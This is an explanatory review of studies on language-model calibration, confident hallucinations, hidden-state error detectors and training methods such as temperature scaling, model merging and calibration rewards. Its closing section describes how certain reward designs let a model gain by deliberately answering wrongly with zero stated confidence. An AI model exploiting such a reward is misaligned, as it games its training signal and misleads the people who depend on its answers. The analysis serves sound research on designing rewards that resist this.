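Base models become too uncertain in long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the average per-token entropy of a model's predictions as it writes its own text with its average per-token loss on text written by people. In a calibrated model, the two are equal. They gave models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters the opening of an encyclopedia article, a story or a program, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens.

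Entropy started close to the loss, then rose as the text went on, while the loss on human text stayed roughly constant. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulated errors. The model occasionally picks a rare token, and the unfamiliar context this creates makes its next predictions less certain.

Excess entropy fell slowly as models grew. In the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, it shrank roughly as N^−0.13 for articles and stories and N^−0.35 for code, where N is the number of parameters. At those rates, a 28-fold increase in size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, would cut it by about 35% for articles and stories and 69% for code. The two older families improved less, with almost no change on articles and stories.

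A simple model of rare tokens explains the difference between text and code. Suppose that the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to r^−α. The chance of producing a token that appeared only once among m training examples then falls as

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

Because ordinary text keeps introducing new rare words, its α is near 1, which makes the exponent almost zero. Code has an α of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. At the exponent of −0.10 predicted for stories, reducing the problem tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

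Excess entropy in long texts can coexist with overconfidence in short answers. The excess builds up over hundreds of tokens, but the main test asked for brief answers, and entropy was still close to the loss at the start of a text. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowered entropy, and in the largest models it fell below the loss. Tuning had a stronger effect on larger models within Qwen2.5, but not consistently in other families.

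### Why stated confidence looks better in larger models

Users usually see a model's confidence only if its response includes a percentage. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen prompted eleven tuned models for a multiple-choice answer and a confidence percentage. The table shows the Qwen2.5 results on ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

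| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, ARC-Challenge | 33.7% | 49.7 | 0.52 |
| 14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 2.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 63.1 | 0.48 |
| 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 12.9 | 0.63 |

ECE fell dramatically with model size because accuracy rose toward stated confidence, which was high at every size. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved much less. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 89% and an ECE of only 6.8 points, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding the errors.

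If rising accuracy causes the improvement, the improvement should disappear on a task where accuracy can't rise much. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and estimate the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability for any guess. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average.

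Llama 3.1 70B was slightly more accurate than the 8B model (53.5% against 48.4%), but its average confidence was much higher (72.0% against 59.9%). Its ECE was therefore worse, at 18.5 points against 14.2. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rule about size, but it shows that a larger model is not always better calibrated.

Difficulty had a similar effect across all eleven models in the study. When guesses had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being correct was 9.6%. On some easier tests, such as science trivia, most models were underconfident. A new model may therefore look well calibrated on an old benchmark mainly because the questions are easy for it.

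### Which kind of calibration gets worse?

The claim that calibration degrades with scale has support in one narrow sense. On short factual questions, some instruction-tuned models give confident wrong answers far more often than calibrated first-token probabilities would allow, and all the models over the 2% limit have at least 3 billion parameters. Some of the excess may come from the choice of token or from grading, but an excess of 18% of all questions is hard to dismiss.

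ECE stays low or falls with model size in most base models, and it usually falls in tuned ones as they become more accurate, so the data do not support the broader claim that ECE rises with size. The data also do not show that F rises, because the small models' confident answers could have been just as unreliable, only rarer. As models grow, overconfidence may simply move from moderate probabilities to very high ones, where an entropy alarm can no longer detect it.

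Liang and colleagues could test this by also counting the correct answers with entropy below 0.1 in their existing runs. That count would give F for each of the twelve models and show whether a confident answer from a larger model is more or less likely to be true.

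## Do hidden states reveal the errors that output entropy misses?

Liang and colleagues argue that the last hidden state, h, still contains a signal that the model lacks a fact, and that the LM head removes this signal. If so, a detector that reads h directly should catch confident errors that entropy misses. Their own detector separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly in several tests, but much of that success comes from how they built the detector. Other detectors recover part of the signal, and some need only the model's outputs.

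### Distance to the nearest known fact

The detector measures how far h is from the hidden states of facts the model answers correctly. For each such fact i, Liang and colleagues ask the question in several wordings and average the resulting hidden states to get a centre, m_i. The geometric margin of a new question x is the distance from its hidden state to the nearest centre:

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

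A large margin is the warning sign. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the logit gap was twice the first coordinate of h. Suppose three wordings of a known question give the states (3, 2), (3, −1) and (3, −1). Their centre is (3, 0), so the first wording has a margin of 2, while an unfamiliar question at (3, 9) has a margin of 9. Without rescaling, both states have a logit gap of 6 and a top probability of 0.998, so only the margin distinguishes them.

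The table compares margin with entropy on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last two columns give the share of right answers a system would have to refuse in order to catch every wrong one.

| Test | Questions | AUROC, margin | AUROC, entropy | Refused, margin | Refused, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up codes, all conditions | 450 | 0.993 | 0.968 | – | – |
| Made-up codes, learned against unseen entities | 300 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0% | 99.5% |
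| Capitals, languages and continents, no adapter | 196 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0% | 89.3% |
| TruthfulQA, no adapter | 817 | 0.858 | 0.656 | – | – |

The 99.5% figure makes entropy look worse than it is for most purposes, because a slightly higher threshold would refuse few correct codes and still catch most invented ones. That threshold would miss the confident errors, but margin caught all of them, since every learned code had a margin below 32 and every invented code had a margin above 104.

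### Only right answers have centres

In the test on capitals, languages and continents, the model answered 149 questions correctly and 47 incorrectly. Liang and colleagues made centres only for the correctly answered questions. They therefore compared each of these with a centre made from rewordings of the same question, but could compare each wrongly answered question only with centres for other questions. This would produce a large separation even if the hidden states contained no information about whether the answer was right.

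The published averages allow a rough check because they include how much farther away the second-nearest centre was. If a right answer's nearest centre is its own, removing that centre would make its margin equal to the second-nearest distance.

| Questions | Mean distance to nearest centre | Mean distance to second-nearest centre |
|---|---|---|
| Learned codes, familiar wording | 22.0 | 133.4 |
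| Learned codes, new wording | 34.9 | 132.2 |
| Codes for unseen entities | 133.1 | 142.5 |
| Ordinary facts, answered correctly | 44.7 | 80.9 |
| Ordinary facts, answered wrongly | 87.5 | 102.2 |

For ordinary facts, removing each question's own centre would shrink the difference between right and wrong answers from 42.8 to 6.6. For made-up codes, the difference would almost disappear, with learned entities averaging 133.4 and unseen ones 133.1. Margin therefore mostly detects whether a question has its own centre. For the made-up codes, looking up the entity's name in the training set would provide the same information.

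A linear probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using only the hidden state, reached an AUROC of 0.809 on the same 196 facts. Liang and colleagues conclude that margin captures structure the probe misses. But the probe was almost certainly tested on questions left out of its training, because with 2,048 inputs and 196 examples it could have fitted its training data perfectly. Margin, by contrast, had a centre for every right answer it was tested on.

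The fair control would be to build centres for the wrongly answered questions too, then test whether different wordings of a known question cluster more tightly than those of an unknown one. Liang and colleagues' theory predicts that they do, because training on a fact creates a stable region, or basin, towards which hidden states converge, and unlearned facts have none. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) argues that wrong answers also have stable basins, which are harder to leave than those of right answers. Intervening at a single step turned a correct run into a hallucinated one in 87.5% of cases, whereas the correction rate peaked at 29.2% in a sweep over steps at layer 20, against a baseline of 10.4%. If wrong answers also form tight clusters, giving them centres would remove most of margin's advantage.

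### New topics and new wordings

Margin does badly when the centres come from a different kind of question. Liang and colleagues built centres from capitals only and applied them to the other two groups:

| Questions | AUROC, margin from capital centres | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Languages (40) | 0.171 | 1.000 |
| Continents (36) | 0.528 | 0.512 |
| Both together | 0.849 | 0.670 |

On the language questions, margin did worse than chance because wrong answers tended to be closer to the capital centres than right ones. Entropy ranked the same answers perfectly, but with 40 questions, both results may depend on a handful of errors.

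The pooled AUROC of 0.849 is misleading. A pooled AUROC averages over all pairs of one wrong and one right answer. When it is higher than the AUROC within either group, the excess must come from pairs that span the two groups, such as a wrong answer about a continent and a right answer about a language. Here margin mainly separated the two kinds of question, and the model happened to make more errors on one kind.

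A small network trained to predict margin from hidden states on questions about capitals transferred somewhat better. It scored 1.000 on languages but only 0.620 on continents.

On TruthfulQA, substring matching marked only 59 of the model's 817 answers as correct, and the centres were computed from those 59, so the built-in advantage applies here too. Liang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.999 or 1.000 in several categories, including law and economics, but with only 59 correct answers across so many categories, some have very few. With centres from capitals, margin's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 0.476.

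The result on made-up codes also depended on how the model learned them. The 0.993 came from an adapter trained on 53 wordings of each question. When Liang and colleagues trained feedforward adapters on a single wording, margin separated learned from unseen entities with an AUROC of 0.948 for 25 entities, 0.718 for 200 and 0.434 for 1,600. An entity can therefore have a centre without having a small margin. After single-wording training, the hidden states for one entity probably vary so much with the wording that their average is not close to any of them. Training on varied wordings seems to bring them closer together. Facts in ordinary text do appear in many wordings, but rare facts, which a model is most likely to get wrong, appear in few.

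Margin also misses errors on facts the model has learned. When the prompt contained a conflicting code, most answers were wrong, but the nearest centre belonged to the correct entity in 96% of cases. No measure taken at the first digit, including margin, reached an AUROC of 0.75. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked by rewording prompts are similar.

### The signal can fade before the head

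If the LM head removes the signal that an answer is likely wrong, that signal should still be intact in the last hidden state. Liang and colleagues checked this layer by layer in one adapter, which they had trained alongside a small network to predict correctness. The AUROCs measure how well learned entities can be distinguished from unseen ones.

| Layer | 12 | 18 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 33 | 36 (last) |
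|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUROC | 0.928 | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.725 |

Margin was most informative at layers 28 to 30 and had lost about half of its advantage over chance by the last layer. The head takes only the last layer as input, so it cannot have caused that loss. The information may still be present in the last layer in a form that distance doesn't detect. The last layers reshape the hidden state to select a token, and those changes could obscure smaller differences. The drop also doesn't occur in every case, since the main adapter reached 0.993 at its final layer.

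Probes on ordinary facts show the same pattern, but more weakly. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) trained a probe on every layer of three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language benchmarks, the probes were most accurate at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and layers 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen, and accuracy fell slightly towards the output. A detector therefore works better when it reads a middle or late-middle layer than when it reads the final hidden state.

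### A probe on natural confident errors

The most direct evidence on confident errors comes from Liang and colleagues' 17-model run on TriviaQA. They trained linear probes only on answers that were not confident, using hidden states from about three-quarters of the way through each model, and then applied the probes to confident answers. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy.

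The probe was tested on new questions and on a type of error absent from its training, so it had no built-in advantage like the one margin had. Its success is good evidence that hidden states contain information about confident errors that entropy lacks.

It also missed a lot. Liang and colleagues infer from the 0.75 that about 25% of confident errors leave no internal signal, but AUROC isn't a percentage of errors detected. Suppose a probe ranks a share q of the errors above every right answer and scores the rest at random. Its AUROC is then

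$$q + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

which equals 0.75 when q is one half. On that reading, half of the confident errors would be invisible to the probe. Some of those might still be visible to a probe trained on confident answers, one that reads another layer, or one that isn't linear.

### Higher scores on answers the model did not write

Many published probes score far above 0.75. Aiersilan's reached between 0.904 and 1.000 on four benchmarks, while methods that sample several answers never got above 0.541. But in these tests the benchmark, not the model, supplied a true and a false answer to each question, and the probe read the model's hidden state after the model processed one of them. That hidden state may reflect that "Berlin" is a strange answer to a question about the capital of France even if the model is unlikely to generate it. As Aiersilan notes, the sampling methods could not have done well,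 because they measured how much the model's own answers varied and did not use the supplied one.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) uses the same kind of test to study what form the signal takes. It averages the hidden states of true answers and false answers separately, and calls the direction from one average to the other the mean shift. The results below are averages over three models and three datasets.

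| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| That direction and four others | 0.891 |
| Every direction, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Every direction except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The last row is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' claim that the signal depends on a single direction, because it would look much the same for almost any data. Once the mean-shift direction is removed, true and false answers have the same average in every remaining direction, so a linear classifier has almost nothing to use. The first row is more informative. One direction achieves about three-quarters of the full probe's improvement over chance, and the rest of the hidden state adds a useful amount, probably in part by cancelling noise.

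The direction also changes between datasets, whose mean shifts were nearly at right angles to each other (cosine about 0.12). In a pilot on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues applied the direction learned from supplied answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written, and the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477. So a high score on supplied answers is poor evidence that a probe will detect a model's own errors, including the confident ones.

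### How much do hidden states add to the output?

Output entropy is a weak baseline because it reduces the whole output to one number. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tests hidden states against a much stronger baseline, a classifier trained on the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token scores, and the agreement between repeated samples. The paper measures how much adding a hidden-state probe raises the classifier's AUROC.

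The experiments ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to recall the standard identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an identifier that doesn't exist counted as an error. Hidden states added 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. In the second, a multiple-choice test, hidden states added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but the Llama gain fell to 0.039 when the output classifier also received the model's full reply.

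Hidden states added little on the recall task because the identifier alone already predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The classifier could learn from labelled examples which identifiers were fake, so its accuracy reveals little about the model's own uncertainty. The multiple-choice task is a better test of whether hidden states contain signs of error that the output lacks, and there they gave a real but modest improvement. Li and colleagues did not separate confident errors from hesitant ones, and the improvement could be larger among the confident ones, where token scores help least.

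### Signals that softmax removes

Some of the lost information may still be in the logits. Softmax discards their overall level. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, use that level to detect errors. They compare the logit of the token the model chose at one step with the total over all logits at the next step:

$$\ell_{\text{chosen}}^{(i)} - \ln \sum_j e^{\ell_j^{(i+1)}}$$

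If a logit is read as an unnormalised score for the whole text up to and including that token, the scores of all possible continuations at the next step should add up to that logit. Spilled energy is the difference between the chosen logit and the next step's total. If the logit is 12 and the total is 14, the spilled energy is −2.

Ordinary training doesn't force the two terms to match. Raising every logit at the next step by 5 would change the discrepancy to −7 without affecting any probability or the loss. The theory therefore doesn't explain why spilled energy should track errors, but in practice it often does. The table gives average AUROCs over nine benchmarks. The probe column averages over probes that were each trained on one of the nine, so most of its scores come from testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

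| Model | Spilled energy | Logit of the answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, base | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, spilled energy reached 0.87 for the tuned Llama model. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.84 there, but probes trained on other datasets scored between 0.54 and 0.78. Spilled energy was close to chance on some benchmarks, including one of film reviews. Applying it only to the tokens that contain the answer raised its average score by 24 percentage points.

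Minut and colleagues did not compare spilled energy with entropy in these tests or report results for confident errors. The method is still promising for confident errors because two answers with equally low entropy can have different spilled energy. It also weakens the claim that the head removes signs of error, since it uses only the head's outputs. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) similarly scores groups of sampled answers by their logits to cover cases where probabilities fail.

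Other detectors rely more directly on output probabilities, so they still miss confident errors. Villani and colleagues combine the average entropy over a reply with its highest value at any token. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this combination matched methods that need several samples. The highest value could catch an answer that starts with a confident first name and continues with an uncertain surname, but not one with near-zero entropy at every token.

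*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures how far the last hidden state is from the boundary at which the model would switch to another token, and finds that wrong answers tend to be closer to it. For the top two tokens, that distance is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert}$$

which is the logit gap divided by the distance between the two tokens' rows in the head. Confident errors have wide gaps, so they usually lie far from the boundary, where right answers do.

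### Errors the model repeats every time

Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, relies on disagreement between the samples. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Palau ten times, and it answers Koror five times, Ngerulmud three times and Melekeok twice. The entropy is 1.03 nats, a clear warning. If it gives the wrong answer, Koror, all ten times, the entropy is zero, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times.

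Grouping answers by meaning can even hide a warning that token entropy would give. When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer but varies how it opens the reply, entropy at the first token is high and semantic entropy is zero. Ignoring that variation is reasonable because it is unrelated to the fact in question, but the error still goes unnoticed.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, designed a detector for these repeated errors. They suggest that a model holds well-learned facts robustly, while a memorised mistake is fragile, so that a small disturbance changes how the model would need to adjust its weights to keep the answer. The method has four steps:

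1. The model answers the question, and a separate program finds the name or other entity in the answer.
2. The method treats that entity as if it were correct and calculates the gradient g, the direction in which training would change the last layer's weights.
3. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the question and calculates the gradient again, giving g′.
4. The score is the size of the first gradient multiplied by how much the direction changed:

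$$S = \lVert g \rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

Liew and colleagues tested it on repeated errors by sampling five answers to each question and keeping only the questions on which the answers largely agreed in meaning. The table gives AUROCs on that subset. The discrete version of semantic entropy counts the answers in each group of answers with the same meaning, without weighting them by probability.

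| Model and dataset | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Discrete version | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

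The gradient score was best in every row. It beat the next-best method by a large margin on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the trivia questions and Google searches, which are closer to the main test of C.

The subset was also less extreme than its description suggests. If the model had given the same answer in every sample, the discrete version would have been zero for every question and its AUROC exactly 0.5. It reached 0.76, so some answers must have varied. The gradient score may do worse on errors with almost no variation, because the gradient contains the factor y − p from training, the target minus the predicted probability. For an answer with a probability of 0.999, this factor is 0.001, so the first part of the score shrinks as the model becomes more certain, whether the answer is right or wrong.

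Liew and colleagues also tried taking the gradient in the LM head instead of the last layer, but this did worse on every dataset. For Llama 3 on SQuAD, the AUROC across all questions fell from 0.77 to 0.55. They attribute this to saturated probabilities, but saturation shrinks the gradient in both places by the same factor, so something else must explain the difference. They acknowledge that the method could also flag rare true facts as errors, because models may hold those in a fragile way too.

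### Do the detectors improve with model size?

Lee and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their probes scored between 0.86 and 0.91 for models under 2 billion parameters and close to 0.98 for the largest Llama model. Larger models therefore seem to represent the difference between true and false answers more clearly, at least for answers they did not generate themselves.

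Minut and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemma and found that spilled energy rose from 0.69 at 1 billion parameters to 0.76 at 4 billion. Liew and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Liang and colleagues claim that margin improves with size, but they measured it in only one language model, so their evidence comes from the small networks that memorised codes. Unseen entities had 1.2 times the margin of learned ones in the narrowest network and 153 times in the widest. But these networks are a poor guide to margin in language models, just as they are to C.

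None of these comparisons shows how well a detector finds confident errors at each model size. The 17-model TriviaQA run came closest, with probes on models from 0.36 to 72 billion parameters, but Liang and colleagues report only a single AUROC of 0.75 for the confident errors. If AUROC rises with model size, hidden states could help catch some of the errors that entropy misses as C grows, but if it falls, the largest models would have the errors that are hardest to detect by either method.

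## Can changes to training or decoding reduce confident errors?

The simplest way to lower C is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before softmax. Developers can also limit the logits during training, reward a model for expressing uncertainty, or add a separate output for confidence. For each method, it matters whether confident errors become rarer and whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before.

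### Dividing the logits by a temperature

In the wide-gap example about Palau, a temperature of 2 narrows the logit gap from 7 to 3.5. Koror's probability falls from 0.9988 to 0.954, and entropy rises from 0.010 to 0.22 nats. The model still answers Koror, but the answer no longer counts as confident.

Halving the logits also halves the mean gap Δ̄, so the law for C becomes

$$C = \exp\left(-\frac{T\,\Delta^*}{\bar{\Delta}}\right)$$

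For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, raising the temperature to T = 2 lowers the predicted confident fraction C from 0.206 to about 0.04, or from 99 confident errors to 20. The real figure would probably be lower, because the logits of lower-ranked tokens also move closer to that of the top token, which gives those tokens more probability and raises the cutoff Δ\*. If the rule that Narashiman and colleagues found for ranked logits held across the whole vocabulary, C would fall below 0.01.

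Temperature scaling does not improve any of the answers, though, and a right answer with the same logits as Koror would lose just as much certainty. Scaling keeps all logit gaps in the same order, so an AUROC calculated from the gap is the same at every T. Entropy depends on all the logits, so its ranking can change, but the method does not favour right answers over wrong ones. An alarm with a suitably adjusted threshold would catch roughly the same errors as before.

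Temperature scaling is still useful for calibration. Developers can use questions with known answers to choose a temperature T that makes average confidence match accuracy. If instruction tuning only doubled every logit, T = 2 would undo it exactly. Sampling at a high temperature makes the text more random, so a system can calculate entropy from the scaled logits and generate text from the original ones.

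The confident fraction of hallucinations, C, depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the information the model has learned. A drop in C makes the remaining errors easier to find only if AUROC also improves.

### Limiting the logits during training

The table lists four ways to restrain logits or probabilities during training. Here w is a weight, g its gradient, η the learning rate, K the vocabulary size, and Z the sum of e^ℓ over all tokens in the vocabulary. Each method's strength depends on ω, ε, λ or c.

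| Method | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | w becomes (1 − ηω)w − ηg | Keeps weights small |
| Label smoothing | Target y becomes (1 − ε)y + ε/K | Stops training from aiming at a probability of one |
| z-loss | Adds λ(ln Z)² to the loss | Keeps logits in a numerically safe range |
| Soft logit cap | ℓ becomes c·tanh(ℓ/c) | Keeps every logit between −c and c |

Weight decay can limit the gap between logits, but Liu and colleagues advise against using a lot of it because many next tokens in text are nearly certain, and a model needs large logits to predict them well. They suggest that if a future optimiser could first turn the weights in the right direction, developers might stop training early and set the temperature by hand. Their experiments measured loss on text, so they don't show how weight decay affects confidence in factual answers.

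#### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives every token a small share of the target probability. With ε = 0.1 and 30,000 tokens, the right token's target is 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over the vocabulary. A model that matched this target would have a top-two gap of 12.5, far above the usual cutoff of about 5, but its entropy would be 1.36 nats because thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability. C would be zero, and an entropy alarm set at 0.1 would flag right answers as well as wrong ones.

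Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, prove that the penalty added by label smoothing equals the average distance between the highest logit and all the others, to within a constant. They instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with and without smoothing and tested them on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Smoothing reduced calibration error but barely changed accuracy.

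Label smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than in the 8-billion one. Huang and colleagues argue that small models with large vocabularies are less able to become overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also proposes smoothing, after finding that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Both results are for average calibration on multiple-choice questions, which may not show what happens to confident errors on trivia.

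#### z-loss and logit caps

The z-loss penalty does not limit the gap between logits, because shifting all the logits by the same amount can remove the penalty without changing the gap. In the wide-gap Palau example, lowering every logit by about 8.5 would bring ln Z to zero and leave the gap at 7. The penalty may prevent failed training runs, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce confident errors.

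A logit cap limits the gap between logits, but only loosely at practical settings. With c = 30, two logits can still differ by almost 60. Ruling out gaps above 5 would require c = 2.5, but then no token in a vocabulary of 30,000 could have a probability above 0.5%, and the model could hardly predict text. Huang and colleagues even argue that capping can push a model towards overconfidence, which gives label smoothing more to correct.

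### Merging base and tuned models

If instruction tuning causes much of the overconfidence, mixing some of the base model back in might reduce it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested this by interpolating between the weights of the two versions. In its simplest form, merging sets each weight to

$$w = (1-\lambda)\,w_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,w_{\text{tuned}}$$

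Their main results use a version that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. Neither version requires further training.

Tuning badly damaged calibration. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.02 to 0.53 in Gemma 3 12B, although neither model's accuracy changed by as much as 3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

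The table shows how merging affected Llama 3.1 8B, with λ = 0.7 on GPQA and λ = 0.9 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Test | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, merged | ECE, tuned | ECE, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |
| BBH | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |

The best mix varied by benchmark, but an even mix worked well across them. Accuracy gains over the tuned model were larger for bigger models, exceeding 4 percentage points for the 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3.

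These results are averages, but a low ECE also limits the number of confident errors. If the ECE was calculated with ten equal confidence bins, the merged Llama model's score of 0.065 on GPQA means that it answered at most about 10% of all questions wrongly with at least 98% confidence. Those answers make up at most 15% of its errors. Given the tuned model's ECE, its share could be much higher but need not be, so we can't calculate how far confident errors fell.

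Merging could also improve the ranking of answers, which temperature scaling cannot do. Yeom and colleagues found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in base models than in tuned ones, so a merged model might recover some of that separation, although ECE would not measure the improvement.

Merging makes the model less safe, because the base model has had no safety training. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity increased as the base model's share of the mix grew. Merging also requires access to both sets of weights.

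### Teaching a model to decline

Abstention training rewards a model for declining to answer instead of guessing. A typical scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining, so guessing scores higher on average than declining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.5 from each score and doubling the results gives 1, −1 and 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule for a confidence target of 50%.

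Successful abstention training could raise C, the share of errors that are confident. The hypothetical medium-sized model made 300 errors, 60 of them confident. If it learned to decline 150 of the questions it had answered wrongly but hesitantly, it would make only 150 errors. C would double from 20% to 40%, while confident errors stayed at 60. Users would be better off, but an entropy alarm would miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

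In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this scheme on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They then told the model never to abstain and asked how confident it was in its answers. Across six other datasets, its ECE averaged 0.35 and its AUROC 0.59, compared with 0.46 and 0.50 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Because the model couldn't decline during the test, these figures don't measure how many errors abstention would have prevented.

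The scheme trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so it does little to teach the model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% one. Damani and colleagues add that a model that learns early in training to decline hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

To teach finer distinctions, Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their method, RLCR, gives the reward

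$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A wrong answer given with complete confidence loses a full point, while one given with zero confidence loses nothing.

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. If the model's evidence makes Koror 60% likely and Ngerulmud 40%, answering Koror with a stated confidence of 0.6 receives 0.36 on average, while answering Ngerulmud with 0.4 receives 0.16. The model therefore does best by giving the most likely answer and stating how likely it is to be right. A reward for correctness alone would not penalize the model for stating 100% confidence every time.

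The next table compares the two rewards on datasets outside the training data. ECE and AUROC use the confidence the model stated in words.

| Dataset | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Correctness only | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | RLCR | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | Correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA | RLCR | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
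| CommonsenseQA | Correctness only | 90.8% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | RLCR | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

On both sets of factual questions, calibration and ranking improved together, which temperature scaling could not have achieved. On CommonsenseQA, the model rewarded only for correctness had the lower ECE, but only because it was nearly certain of every answer and was right 91% of the time. RLCR made the model underconfident there, but much better at ranking its answers.

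Confident errors fell as well. After correctness-only training, ECE on TriviaQA was almost equal to the error rate, so the model must have given nearly all its wrong answers, about 38% of all questions, with close to 100% confidence. After RLCR, ECE was 0.06, which means the model answered at most about 14% of questions wrongly with a stated confidence of 90% or more. On SimpleQA, the same calculation gives a fall from about 88% to at most 39%, so many confident errors may remain on obscure facts.

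Most of the calibration improvement from RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) came from the reward rather than from the model's written analysis of its uncertainty. When the model was told to skip that analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still well below the 0.37 of the model trained only for correctness. RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less, reducing its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23.

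#### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

A small change to the reward can make deliberate errors worthwhile. If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR also rewards this strategy on hard questions. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its best expected reward becomes 2p² − p. This is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, so a deliberate error with zero confidence, which gets a reward of 0, is the better choice.

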